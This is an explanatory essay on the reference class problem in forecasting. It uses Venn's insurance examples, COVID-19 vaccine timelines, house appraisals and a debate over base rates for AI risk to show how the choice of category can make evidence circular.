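# The reference class problem in forecasting new technologies, and how the choice of category can make evidence circular

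## What a reference class is, and why it changes the probability

A reference class is the group of observed cases that a forecaster uses to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. Suppose eight out of ten men aged fifty live another eleven years. An insurer who knows only that a client is a fifty-year-old man can use "men aged fifty" as the reference class and take the base rate, 80%, as the chance that he will reach sixty-one.

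A base rate is usually a starting point. A prior is the probability a forecaster gives an outcome before considering a particular piece of evidence, so the insurer's 80% is a prior with respect to the results of the medical examination. A forecast that starts from the record of similar cases takes the outside view. A forecast built from the details and causes of the case at hand, such as this man's lungs, his work and the climate he lives in, takes the inside view. Most practical forecasts mix the two, and some evidence suggests that people forecast better when they begin with the base rate. But someone has to decide which cases to count before calculating a base rate, and counting them does not settle which ones belong.

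### John Smith's many groups

The Victorian logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty by asking whether an imaginary fifty-year-old, John Smith, would live to sixty-one. One could estimate his chances from the death rate of men his age. Smith also has tuberculosis, and he is an Englishman born in a northern climate. Each of these properties puts him in another group with its own death rate, and he has indefinitely many properties. Venn found no logical reason to treat any one of these groups as the right one for Smith.

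He put invented numbers on a variant of the case. Smith is now thirty, lives in India and has cancer, and an insurer wants to know whether he will survive one more year. The one-year survival rate is 98 in 100 for men aged thirty, 90 in 100 for residents of India, and 20 in 100 for men with cancer. All three figures can be correct, and Smith belongs to all three groups, so his chance of surviving the year is 98%, 90% or 20% depending on which group the insurer uses.

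The conflict is milder when one group lies wholly inside another, as consumptive men lie inside men in general. The narrower table then fits Smith better, and the insurer can keep narrowing until too few cases remain to count. (Narrowed all the way, the group contains only John Smith and gives no frequency.) Venn's harder case has groups that only partly overlap. Suppose that a stay in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and helps nine out of ten consumptives. A consumptive Englishman deciding whether to go can't use the narrower group, because neither group contains the other. Both figures could be true whether almost all consumptive English visitors die there or almost all recover. Venn granted that a sensible person would bet that the disease matters more than the birthplace, but that bet draws on medical knowledge that neither table contains. His own remedy was to count the consumptive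 Englishmen separately.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the problem in its standard form in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). He wrote that to find the probability of a single future event, we must first place it in a suitable reference class. But an event fits many such classes, and they give different probabilities. Philosophers call this ambiguity the reference class problem. Reichenbach recommended using roughly the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which is close to Venn's advice and runs into the same difficulty when the statistics are too sparse.

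### A COVID-19 vaccine, seen from early 2020

China published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, which *Expedited COVID-19 vaccine trials* (2020) gives as the start of the global vaccine effort. Anyone forecasting when a vaccine would arrive could consult several records.

The widest reference class was all vaccine projects. *Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified* (Pronker, Weenen and colleagues, 2013) covered 605 candidate vaccines against infectious diseases, in development at 188 firms between 1998 and 2009. The average vaccine took 10.71 years from preclinical work to the market, and a candidate had a 6% chance of reaching it. A forecaster who chose this class still had to choose between estimates, because other counts of what sounds like the same class gave different answers. *Controlled Human Infections As a Tool to Reduce Uncertainty* (2018)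 put the overall chance of success at around 11% and average timelines at 8 to 18.5 years. *From Bench to the Clinic* cites an analysis of trials from 2000 to 2015 in which 33.4% of candidates reached approval. Part of the gap between 6% and 33.4% arises because the higher figure covers candidates already in human trials, while Pronker and colleagues began with preclinical work.

The 6% is also a chance per project, and only one project needed to succeed. Thompson (2020) counted at least 95 COVID-19 vaccines in development in *How Long Will a Vaccine Really Take?*, a *New York Times* feature of 30 April. If each had an independent 6% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.94⁹⁵, which is above 99%. That figure was not credible, because 95 projects against one virus can all fail for the same reason. HIV projects made up about 13% of the dataset that Pronker and colleagues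 compiled, or some 78 candidates, and none had won approval, although four or five would be expected to at 6% each.

One way to avoid this problem is to count viruses instead of projects. Kaslow (2020), in *Certainty of success*, noted that vaccines existed for 17 viral pathogens, and proposed judging the prospects for a coronavirus vaccine by biological features such as the incubation period and the strength of the immune response. Grouping viruses by these features creates another reference class.

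A second record, and the one journalists quoted most, was the fastest earlier vaccine. Ball recounts in *The lightning-fast quest for COVID vaccines* that the mumps vaccine of the 1960s took four years from viral sampling to approval. This is an odd reference class, with a single member chosen because it was extreme, yet people treated it as the minimum time a vaccine could take. An expert quoted in Akpan's *Why a coronavirus vaccine could take way longer than a year* (2020) said, correctly, that "a year to 18 months would be absolutely unprecedented". But a record shows only how fast anyone has gone under the funding and rules of the time, so it is weak evidence about how fast people could go with far more money and fewer pauses.

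The class that best described the leading candidates was vaccines built on new platforms with emergency funding, and it had no completed cases. (A platform is a general technique for making vaccines. The new one that drew most attention used messenger RNA, which carries instructions the body uses to make a piece of the virus.) The two broader classes, emergency vaccines and new-platform vaccines, suggested different forecasts. Ebola was an emergency case, and its accelerated vaccine took five years according to *Fighting the War Against COVID-19 via Cell-Based Regenerative Medicine* (2020). *Development of a TB vaccine trial site in Africa* (2020) added a reason to distrust the general average here, because the 10.7 years and the 6% came from experience with limited government and industry involvement. The record for new platforms was discouraging. Robert van Exan, a cell biologist with decades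 in the vaccine industry, told Thompson that no one had ever made an RNA vaccine for humans, and Fred Ledley of Bentley University said his group's data suggested a lower chance of approval and longer trials.

Counting forward from 11 January 2020, these records give the following dates.

| Reference class | Record | Date implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vaccine projects, 1998–2009 | 10.71 years on average | September 2030 | Pronker and colleagues |
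| Pandemic influenza vaccines | 8.51 years on average | July 2028 | Pronker and colleagues |
| Accelerated emergency effort (Ebola) | 5 years | January 2025 | *Fighting the War Against COVID-19 via Cell-Based Regenerative Medicine* |
| Fastest earlier vaccine (mumps) | 4 years | January 2024 | Ball |
| HIV vaccines | none after nearly 40 years | none | Thompson |
| RNA vaccines for humans | none | none | Thompson |

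No row comes near the 12 to 18 months that Anthony Fauci, then head of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, was giving in public. To defend a figure like his, a forecaster had to take the inside view and go through the steps, as Thompson's article did. Research on SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases, had already covered much of the first stage. Developers could overlap trial phases that normally run months apart. Manufacturers could build factories before the results came in, and the Gates Foundation had said it would pay for seven, expecting to use two at most. Regulators could allow emergency use before full approval. Each step was plausible on its own, though van Exan thought the haste made the candidates more likely to fail.

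### What forecasters said, and what happened

Published forecasts from that spring and summer fall between the table's estimates and Fauci's. Jacobson (2020), in *The race to create a coronavirus vaccine*, reported on 6 April that vaccines usually take 10 to 15 years, but that experts found 12 to 18 months plausible. At the end of April, Van Exan forecast a vaccine in 2021 or 2022 at the earliest, and he called even that "very optimistic".

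The most exact numbers came from Good Judgment, a company that sells the forecasts of superforecasters, people selected for being the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. It asked them when enough doses of FDA-approved vaccine to inoculate 25 million people would reach distribution in the United States. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Covid-19 Vaccine Is a Long Way Off, Forecasters Say* reports their forecasts as of 25 May 2020: 9% by the end of March 2021, 34% by the end of September 2021, 63% by the end of March 2022, and 37% for later or never. The forecast for later or never had been 51% a week earlier. Fauci had also grown more hopeful, and in late May he spoke of a "good chance" of a vaccine by the end of the year. Law (2020) interviewed Steve Roth, a superforecaster, for *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19*. Roth wanted to believe Fauci but settled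 on mid-2021.

Specialists did not expect a vaccine much sooner. *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 28 vaccine experts from 23 June to 5 July 2020. Their median best estimate for when a vaccine would be available to the general public was September or October 2021, and they gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would fail to show that its vaccine worked. In an international survey, *Physicians' Perspectives on COVID-19* (2020), 23.2% of doctors expected that no useful vaccine would ever arrive. In July 2020, Barney Graham, deputy director of the US Vaccine Research Center, said he had never seen a vaccine take less than about 20 years (Holmes, 2020, *The time of trials*).

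On 2 December 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech's RNA vaccine became the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine to win emergency approval. This was 326 days after the sequence was published, about a twelfth of the average Pronker and colleagues had found. Six days later, a 90-year-old woman in Coventry, England, received the first dose, according to the Simons Foundation's *Scabs and Failure* (2021). Science News' *How COVID-19 vaccines were made so quickly without cutting corners* attributes the speed to decades of earlier work on the technology and to removing the waiting time between steps. These are more or less the reasons given for the inside view in April.

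The superforecasters' 9% looks poor beside this. Good Judgment Open's *How many people in the US will have received one or more* records that between 140 and 150 million people in the United States had received at least one dose by 30 April 2021, a month after the deadline for the 9%. The comparison is rough, because the original question was about FDA-approved vaccines and the first ones were given under emergency authorisation. A 9% event should also happen about one time in eleven, so a single surprise doesn't show that the forecasters judged badly. More notably, their median date fell between October 2021 and March 2022, which was already two years or more earlier than anything in the table except mumps, but still too late.

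In April 2020, forecasters had no frequency to use for the class "new platform with emergency funding". The later success of the first large trials doesn't show that it had been the right class all along. The experts thought the first of those trials had a 40% chance of failing, and if the trials had failed, the HIV row would now look like the obvious precedent.

### Why a new technology is harder than John Smith

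Venn could replace his two conflicting tables with a new one for consumptive Englishmen, because there were plenty of them to count. A COVID-19 vaccine forecaster who looked for emergency efforts using an RNA platform found no past cases, and broadening the search to all emergency efforts added Ebola and little else. An estimate based on one case repeats that case's result. If a manufacturing problem had stretched the Ebola programme from five years to seven, the COVID-19 forecast would have been two years later, even though nobody had learned anything about coronaviruses.

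The insurer also has thousands of clients, so its errors can average out. Venn pointed out that an office could charge Smith by either table and still be right on average over the long run, as long as clients kept arriving in the same proportions. The forecaster of 2020 had only one pandemic to predict, so there were no other cases to offset an error.

Similarity is also harder to judge than the characteristics in Venn's example. A doctor can establish whether Smith has consumption, and a parish register can show whether he is English. Whether a COVID-19 vaccine is "like" the mumps vaccine, or like the HIV vaccine that was never achieved, depends on which features of a virus and a research programme govern speed and success, and that was a large part of what forecasters were trying to find out. Thompson set HIV aside because the new virus did not seem to mutate much and belonged to a familiar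 family. This is a sensible argument about causes, made before any counting began. Pronker and colleagues insisted that pandemic influenza was a "unique and rare situation" which no one should compare with vaccines for other diseases. A reader could take this as a reason to ignore the influenza row for COVID-19 or, since both were pandemics with governments as buyers, to ignore every other row.

The last problem is that some reference classes contain no successes. In April 2020 nobody had licensed a coronavirus vaccine for humans, or an RNA vaccine for humans, or any entirely new vaccine in under four years. Taken literally, a base rate of zero means that the thing cannot happen, but every technology that now exists once had a base rate of zero. The zero for HIV vaccines came from dozens of failed or unfinished projects over nearly four decades, while the zero for RNA vaccines reflected a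 technique that no developer had yet taken through a large human trial. A forecaster should treat the second as much weaker evidence of impossibility than the first, but the count of past successes doesn't determine how much weaker, or what probability above zero to assign.

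## How the choice of category can make evidence circular

In April 2020, a forecaster who already believed that a COVID-19 vaccine would take four years could cite the mumps vaccine, and one who believed it would take ten could cite the average for all vaccines. Both figures were accurate, but if a forecaster's belief determined which figure they looked up, citing it added no support to that belief. A base rate is circular evidence when the opinion it is used to support was the reason for choosing the reference class. Outsiders find this hard to spot because every number can be correct.

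### Setting the weight to fit the opinion

Forecasters who can't decide between two classes often mix them. Call the two base rates r₁ and r₂, and let w be the class weight, the share of influence that the forecaster gives to the first class. The forecast is then

p = w × r₁ + (1 − w) × r₂

A natural reading of w is the probability that the new case will behave like members of the first class. Someone using the formula as intended looks up the two rates, judges the weight from how closely the case resembles each class, and accepts whatever p comes out. Nothing in the arithmetic enforces this order, though. A forecaster who starts with a prior, p₀, can solve for the weight instead:

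w = (r₂ − p₀) / (r₂ − r₁)

Substituting this weight into the first formula cancels both base rates, leaving p = p₀. As long as the prior lies between the two rates, the forecaster gets it back whatever the historical counts were.

In an invented example, a forecaster estimates, before looking at any history, that a new technology has a 2% chance of causing a major disaster. The base rate is 0.1% among ordinary industrial inventions and 20% among technologies with military uses. Giving the ordinary inventions a weight of 0.9045 and the military technologies the rest produces the original 2%. Historians then recheck the military cases and find that half of the supposed disasters never happened, so the base rate for military technologies drops to 10%. If the weights stay the same, the forecast falls to about 1%. If the forecaster resets the weight on ordinary inventions to about 0.81, the forecast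 stays at 2% despite the correction.

| Base rate for military technologies (invented) | Forecast if the weight stays at about 0.90 | Weight that restores 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.9% | 0.95 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 1.0% | 0.81 |
| 1% | 0.2% | none |

In the bottom row, both base rates are below 2%, so no weight between 0 and 1 can reproduce the prior. The forecaster then has to change the forecast or look for a third class.

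Resetting the weight is a mistake because w is supposed to measure resemblance, and a recount of old disasters doesn't usually make a new technology any more or less like a weapon. But if the recount showed that nearly all the disasters involved explosives, and the new technology cannot explode, the forecaster would have a good reason to give the military class less weight, and could state that reason without mentioning the 2%. The 2% may also be sound on other grounds, such as a careful engineering study. The forecaster can then reasonably stay near 2%, but the estimate rests entirely on the study, and citing the two base rates as further support would be misleading.

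### Searching until a class agrees

A forecaster can reach the same result without any weights by trying one reference class after another and stopping at the first whose base rate matches their prior opinion. Suppose the hypothesis is that this opinion is about right, and the evidence is the forecaster's announcement that a reference class matches it. If the forecaster stops only after finding a match, and there is always another class to try, they will eventually make the announcement whether the opinion is right or wrong. The announcement has a probability of 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the announcement should not change anyone's confidence in the opinion.

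Real searches end at some point, so the ratio is usually a little above 1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each class independently has a 50% chance of matching the opinion if the opinion is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. The chance of at least one match in k classes is then 1 − 0.5ᵏ if the opinion is right and 1 − 0.9ᵏ if it is wrong.

| Classes the forecaster is willing to try | Chance of a match if the opinion is right | Chance of a match if it is wrong | Likelihood ratio | New belief of a listener who started at 50% |
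|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 5.0 | 83% |
| 3 | 88% | 27% | 3.2 | 76% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 1.5 | 61% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 96% | 1.04 | 51% |

The classes that the forecaster discarded are also evidence. Suppose the forecaster tried ten and only the last one matched the opinion. Each of the nine failures counts against the opinion, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.9, and all ten results together count against it by about forty to one. A listener who hears only that at least one of the ten matched gets a ratio of 1.5 in the opinion's favour. Forty to one is too strong for real classes, which overlap and so don't fail independently, but the example shows how much a forecaster can hide by reporting only the class that agreed.

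### Appraisers who know the price

House appraisals in the United States provide a large record of people choosing comparison cases when they already know the answer. Mortgage lenders must get an independent appraisal of a house before they lend against it. The appraiser picks a few recent sales of similar houses, adjusts each price for differences such as floor area, and weights the adjusted prices to reach a value. These sales are a reference class, though they yield a price instead of a frequency. The appraiser has also seen the contract, which states the price the buyer and seller have agreed.

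Suppose that three adjusted sale prices are $290,000, $300,000 and $310,000, and the contract price is $304,000. Equal weights give a value of $300,000, which could prevent the loan. Weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 give exactly $304,000.

Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, in *The Influence of Contract Prices and Relationships on Collateral Valuation*, examined 6.5 million appraisals made between 2013 and 2017. When weighting the comparison houses equally would have put the value below the contract price, appraisers used unequal weights to raise it to that price in 69% of cases. When equal weights put the value above the contract price, they used unequal weights to bring it below that price in fewer than 0.5% of cases. The result hardly changed when Eriksen and colleagues controlled for rounding and for each house's distance and similarity, which could justify unequal weights.

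Those data could not show whether appraisers also picked their sales to suit the price. Appraisers reported an average of 34 candidate sales and used about four, but the records did not include their reasons for leaving out the rest. For a companion study, *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, Eriksen, Fout and colleagues found houses that two appraisers had valued within six months of each other, one of them without knowing the contract price. They report that the appraisers who knew the price selected different sales and also weighted them differently. These appraisers were more than twice as likely to value a house at or above the contract price, and their valuations were on average 4.2% to 8.3% higher.

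A base rate chosen to match a forecaster's prior adds no evidence, even if the prior is sensible. A house appraisal that repeats the contract price has the same problem. It may be quite accurate, since two parties with money at stake agreed on that price, but the lender already knew the price and was paying for a second opinion.

### Four ways a class can depend on an opinion

Choosing a class after seeing its rate, as the appraisers did with their sales, is the easiest fault to repair. The class itself may be good, and someone who picked it without knowing the rate could use the same figure as evidence.

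A class defined by its outcome gives no evidence about how likely that outcome is. A sceptic may classify a new worry as a "moral panic", but people reserve that name for fears that turned out to be exaggerated, so every past case was a false alarm. Someone who shares the worry can classify it as an "ignored warning", like those about tobacco and leaded petrol, and find that the harm arrived every time, but both rates follow from the definitions. A usable class needs a criterion that an observer could have applied before the outcome, such as "health fears that newspapers reported widely within a year", and then a count of how many proved justified. The use of the mumps vaccine as a precedent for COVID-19 vaccines had a mild form of this defect, since people chose it for its speed.

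A forecaster can also count one judgement twice, first to classify the new case and then to estimate the base rate for its class. This happens most easily when the class has few members to count. Suppose a forecaster judges that a new technology will escape its makers' control, and so classifies it as an "uncontrollable technology". With no list of such technologies, the forecaster uses the same intuition to estimate how often they end badly. If the judgement warrants a likelihood ratio of 5, it should raise a 2% prior probability of a bad outcome to about 9%. Using it twice multiplies the odds by 25 and raises the probability to about 34%.

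Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, complained of a similar problem in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). He had heard people call a probability "the outside view" when it came from intuition rather than from counting cases. He also described forecasters who combine several methods using weights they pick by feel. He thought people were giving these methods credit that reference classes had earned. He preferred to use the word "analogy" for comparisons based on small samples and loose similarities, so that listeners would know how few cases had been counted.

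The choice of category can depend on earlier beliefs without making the evidence circular. An insurer who groups John Smith with cancer patients rather than with residents of India relies on a medical model in which the disease matters far more than where he lives. That model shapes the forecast, but it is based on evidence from other patients, and a doctor could defend it without any view about Smith's own chances. The insurer can therefore still learn something new from the survival rate of cancer patients.

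### Reversing the rate

To separate the harmless case from the others, it helps to ask whether the forecaster would have kept this class if its base rate had come out the other way. If the two rates in the invented example were swapped, ordinary inventions would have the 20% rate and military technologies the 0.1% rate. A forecaster who honestly thinks the new technology is about nine parts ordinary invention should then forecast roughly 18%. If the same forecaster would instead cut the weight on ordinary inventions to about 0.10 and return to 2%, then resemblance never determined the weight. The appraisal data come close to being such a test, with millions of cases. Appraisers reweighted freely when the average fell short of the contract price, but almost never undercut that price when the average exceeded it.

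*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) gives some experimental support for the habit. One experiment tested how people take in new evidence about social issues, and the other tested how they check their impressions of someone's personality. Prompting participants to consider the opposite corrected their bias more than telling them to be fair did. The support is indirect because neither experiment involved reference classes.

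The test has limits. A strange rate can be a good reason to re-examine a class. If a table showed that nine out of ten new bridges fall down within a year, an engineer would be right to suspect the table. The mistake is to check only the rates one dislikes. The test's question has no sensible answer for a class defined by its outcome. The rate of false alarms among moral panics, for example, could not have been different, and that is enough to disqualify the class. The test can also miss double counting, since a forecaster may be sincerely attached to the class. In that case, it helps more to ask what would remain of the record if the forecaster withdrew the judgement that put the new case in the class. Because these checks rely on honest answers to hypothetical questions, a forecaster does better to choose the class before looking up its rate.

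### Models come before classes

The harmless case may be more common than it looks, because every choice of class depends on some belief about what matters. David Manheim (2020) argues this in *Multitudinous outside views*, drawing on his experience as a superforecaster. His example is predicting Tesla's share price six months ahead. The price had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year but now stood at $1,800, so its history was a poor guide. The class of all stocks was worse, and the class of car makers was worse still. Few stocks had risen ninefold in a year, and those that had were not much like Tesla. Manheim ended up using options, which are contracts whose prices reflect how far traders expect a share to move. A forecaster needs a theory of how markets work to know that option prices are useful for this question.

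Manheim does the same with Kim Jong Un's life expectancy. North Korean men live to 68 on average. Kim's father reached 70 and his grandfather 82, but his brother died at 46. Dictators seem a better reference class than relatives. Dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme seem better still, but Kim is the only one. A demographer and a political scientist would choose different classes from this list because they have different ideas about what is likely to kill him, which Manheim summarises as "models induce reference classes".

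A reader of Manheim's essay gave another example, from the forecasting site Metaculus. The question was whether Ghislaine Maxwell, then in jail awaiting trial, would be alive on 1 January 2021. One forecaster started from the death rate of American women aged 58, about 0.3%, and argued that the evidence was far too weak to justify raising the estimate to 10%. Another rejected the actuarial table because the uncertainty did not come from natural death. The choice of class therefore determined both the starting figure and how much evidence a forecaster would need to reach 10%.

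If Manheim is right that an inside view picks the reference class, the outside view cannot be a wholly independent check on the inside view. He himself raises the worry that it may be "inside-views all the way down". But a base rate that depends on a model is circular only when the model also depends on the forecast. The model he used for Tesla's share price did not depend on his forecast, and traders had tested it on many other shares. By his own account, he read the probabilities off the options market and easily beat superforecasters who had built their own price models.

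A good model also leaves forecasters less room to pick a reference class that suits them. Another reader pointed out that N stocks can form 2ᴺ groups, which is over a thousand for ten stocks, and suggested putting weights on the plausible ones. Manheim replied that weights were better than nothing but that the model should come first. Once a forecaster treats share prices as a random walk, in which each move is independent of the last, they need to look up how widely the prices of similar shares have swung. The choice of similar shares then matters much less.

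The remedy works for shares because there are so many of them. Manheim conceded that reference classes are much less valuable for predicting the lifespans of dictators. He guessed that the economist Robin Hanson would compare the impact of AI with that of supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet drawn much investment, and that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky would compare it with the evolution of intelligence. Each comparison follows from a model of what AI is, and neither model has a record of tested predictions close to that of the models used to price options. Manheim advised consulting several models.

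### Thomas Larsen and the superforecasters

The charge of circularity came up directly in 2026, in the comments under a post by Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario. Larsen had argued that superforecasters' opinions about AI risk should have almost no influence on other people's views. One reason was that superforecasters had repeatedly underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on standard tests. Another was that the arguments he had heard from them mostly relied on the low base rate of human extinction from new technology. He thought that stronger arguments about AI itself made that base rate obsolete, because a superintelligent system would be more like a new and smarter species.

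A commenter called this somewhat circular, because Larsen was using his own views about good reasoning on AI to dismiss the superforecasters who disagreed with those views. Larsen answered that he had not meant to set base rates aside. He thought most of the dispute was about which base rate to use, and that AI was closer to a new species than to a normal technology. He agreed that he was reasoning from his own views but denied that this was circular. He said that one legitimate reason to defer to someone is finding their arguments correct, and that he had been explaining why that particular reason did not apply here.

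On this narrow point Larsen seems right. Anyone judging an argument has to use their own judgement, and finding it weak is a fair reason not to defer to it. His reasoning would become circular if he treated the superforecasters' choice of class as a sign of poor judgement, then cited that poor judgement to support his own choice. His answer also leaves open whether his own choice is circular for another reason. If he classes AI with new species because of what it can do, and has evidence of those abilities that doesn't depend on a forecast of doom, his choice resembles the insurer's. But hardly anyone has a count of how often the arrival of a smarter species ended badly for the existing ones. He could easily be using the belief that AI would overpower humanity both to choose the class and to estimate the rate, which would count that belief twice.

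His point about track records is less vulnerable to circularity, because a forecast of a test score is right or wrong whatever class AI belongs to. The commenter accepted it as real evidence and asked how far it should extend. People who predicted AI test scores better than the superforecasters did have shown skill at one group of questions, but deciding whether questions about catastrophe belong in the same group is also a reference class problem.

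### Optimists and pessimists

The same suspicion falls on people who expect AI to turn out well. A critic could say that the essay "AI as Normal Technology", which classes AI with earlier technologies, appeals to readers because they would like it to be true. Even if that is so, it doesn't show whether its authors chose the class for its comforting record, or whether the class is a good one. An optimist could just as easily say that people drawn to AI safety like the comparison with a new species because it makes their work important.

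There is little reason to expect this bias on only one side. Ditto (2019) is a meta-analysis of 51 studies in which liberals and conservatives judged information that was identical except for which side it favored. Both groups rated the information as more valid when it favored their own side, and to about the same degree. The studies were about politics, so they apply to AI forecasting only by analogy, but they are a reason to be wary of assuming that only one's opponents choose convenient reference classes.

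*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026) accepts that AI belongs in the same class as earlier technological revolutions, but draws a gloomy conclusion from them. Farming and industry eventually made people richer, but the essay argues that most of those who lived through the change were worse off, for some ten thousand years with farming and about a century with industry. An optimist who counts the eventual benefits and a pessimist who counts harm during the transition can therefore agree on the reference class and still get opposite base rates from the same cases.

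Farming and industry had inspired the author's argument, so they could not also test it. To widen the sample, the author asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations in history and then for their near-term effects. It listed benefits such as cheap, strong tools. The author then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had done more harm than good to most of the people immediately affected, and ChatGPT gave five such cases. The author discloses these questions and admits that the last one was leading.

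It also allows for exceptions, including vaccines and sanitation, but choosing them this way comes close to defining a class by its outcome. ChatGPT suggested the printing press as another beneficial technology, and the author left it out because religious conflict and propaganda followed it. But the essay also proposes a rule that someone could apply in advance: technologies that change production and coordination tend to help the powerful first and hurt others, while technologies that meet a need directly, as vaccines do, tend to be good from the start. That rule could fail on a new case, which makes it more useful than a list sorted by results. The essay concedes that there are too few cases to rely on, and that a reader's opinion about what is different this time could easily outweigh the base rate.

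## Rules for picking the right class

A rule that a forecaster could apply in advance might choose the reference class as well as decide which cases belong in it. A forecaster who commits to such a rule before looking up any base rate can't search for a rate that suits them, and two forecasters with opposite opinions must report the same number if they use the same rule and records. If lenders had told house appraisers exactly how to choose and weight past sales, the appraisers could not have adjusted the weights to reach the contract price.

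Henry Kyburg (2013), in *Objective Probability*, made the most ambitious case for rules of this kind. He thought probability could be objective in the way that logic is, with evidence determining a probability as premises determine a conclusion, regardless of what anyone would like to conclude. He thought this was possible for one-off events too. Every coin toss is unique in its exact time, place and momentum, but it is still a coin toss. Whether a friend will be at home tonight also looks like a unique event, yet anyone who knows him well has some idea how often he goes out on weeknights. Kyburg did not regard the choice of relevant features as a matter of taste, because people learn from experience which ones matter.

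An invented record makes the rules easier to compare. Of 40 past technologies, 8 failed. Five of the 40 were autonomous, meaning they acted without a human operator, and 3 of those 5 failed, compared with 5 of the other 35. A forecaster judging how likely a new autonomous technology is to fail would estimate 20% from the whole record, but 60% from the autonomous cases alone.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

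Reichenbach told forecasters to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". When two classes overlap, he recommended using their common part, as Venn did with the consumptive Englishmen. If nobody has statistics for the common part, someone should collect them.

The philosopher Alan Hájek raised two objections in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007). One is that "reliable" is vague. In the invented record, the rule gives 60% if five cases are enough for reliable statistics and 20% if they are not.

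Sampling theory can make the word more precise. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, points out that statisticians can calculate the likely error of an estimate, which shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. For 3 failures in 5 cases, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 95%, and for 8 in 40 it is about 9% to 36%. The intervals show how unreliable the smaller class is, but the forecaster still has to decide how much unreliability to accept in exchange for a class that resembles the new case more closely. One forecaster might require at least ten members, and another might accept five. Either minimum is reasonable if the forecaster sets it before seeing the 20% and the 60%, because a forecaster who has seen them can pick the minimum that gives the preferred answer.

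Hájek's other objection is that narrowness can't rank classes that only partly overlap, which was the difficulty in Venn's Madeira example. Franklin repeats an old example about a man called Jones, who is a Texan and a philosopher. Suppose that 99% of Texans are millionaires, that 1% of philosophers are, and that nobody has counted Texan philosophers. Franklin calls this problem unsolved. When the two rates are close it hardly matters, but when they conflict this badly he thinks people may be reduced to arguing about whether being a Texan or being a philosopher has more to do with wealth. (Hájek's own answer was to stop looking for a single right class and treat probabilities as relative to a class from the start.)

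Reichenbach's rule gives forecasters less freedom to choose a class. A forecaster who has reliable figures for autonomous technologies can't switch to technologies in general just because they prefer the broader rate. But the rule only helps choose among classes that someone has thought to count, and a forecaster with a strong opinion may be quicker to count some classes than others.

### The broadest homogeneous class

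Taken literally, Reichenbach's rule also requires forecasters to narrow a class by irrelevant properties. If reliable statistics existed for autonomous technologies launched on a Tuesday, a forecaster assessing a Tuesday launch would have to use them and ignore launches on other days. Franklin amends the rule so that only relevant properties count. The philosopher Wesley Salmon had earlier built an account of statistical explanation on a similar idea.

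Salmon's rule is to use the broadest homogeneous class. A class is homogeneous if no known and relevant property divides it into parts with different base rates. The forecaster first splits the record by every known property that changes the rate. As the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains, two combinations of properties then belong together whenever the outcome is equally probable under both. If Tuesday launches have the same base rate as other launches, for example, they go in the same class, which gives the forecaster more cases to count.

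This rule is stricter than Reichenbach's because a critic can reject a class by finding one property that divides it into groups with different failure rates. Someone who insists on the 20% failure rate for all technologies has to explain why autonomy should be ignored, even though it separates a group with a 60% failure rate from one with a 14% rate.

Some property can always divide a class. For example, "being one of the eight that failed" splits the 40 technologies perfectly. Salmon therefore allowed only properties that pick out members without using their outcomes. Even so, *Statistical Explanation*, an article about his model, argues that scientific explanations cannot in general meet the condition. Salmon's *Comments on 'Hempel's ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa* (1974) discusses a similar worry, that objectively homogeneous classes exist only in special cases, such as a class whose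 members all share the outcome. If every failure had causes, a forecaster who knew all of them could keep dividing the class until each group contained only failures or only successes. Someone who could measure each coin's momentum could do the same with coin tosses.

One response is to consider only the properties people know about at the time. A class can then be homogeneous today and stop being so when someone discovers a new risk factor. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that statistical explanation always depends on a state of knowledge. Salmon disagreed, and Hanna's *Objective Homogeneity Relativized* describes Salmon's later attempt to define homogeneity independently of what anyone knew. A forecaster can accept Hempel's version, since a forecast has to use present knowledge. But the class then depends on which properties people have studied, and someone who expects trouble from autonomous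 machines has more reason to study autonomy.

Small records cause a more practical problem. Almost any property will split 40 cases into groups with at least slightly different failure rates, even if it has nothing to do with failure. If the five autonomous technologies had instead been five chosen at random, at least three of them would still have been failures about 5% of the time. Salmon's definition concerns the true rates, but a forecaster has only the observed ones, so the forecaster needs a way to judge whether a difference is more than luck before splitting the record.

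### Kyburg's rules for classes that conflict

Kyburg dealt with small samples by giving each class a range instead of a single rate. A class with no data gets the range from 0 to 100%, so every class has a statistic and nobody needs to decide which statistics are reliable enough. Two ranges conflict when neither contains the other. *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013) describes a program that applied the rules and illustrates them with the chance that the New York Mets will win their next baseball game.

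Suppose the Mets win between 30% and 50% of their home games. The next game is at home with a particular pitcher and batter, and nobody has figures for that combination, so its range is 0 to 100%. Kyburg treats the two ranges as agreeing because the wider one contains the narrower one, and the forecaster uses the narrower range even though it comes from the broader class. If the combination instead had a range of 10% to 60% and home games one of 40% to 80%, neither range would contain the other. The ranges would then conflict, and the forecaster would use the more specific class. Ranges can also conflict when the classes overlap but neither is part of the other, such as home games at 40% to 80% and games with that batter at 30% to 70%. Under Kyburg's rules, the forecaster can use neither class and has to look for another.

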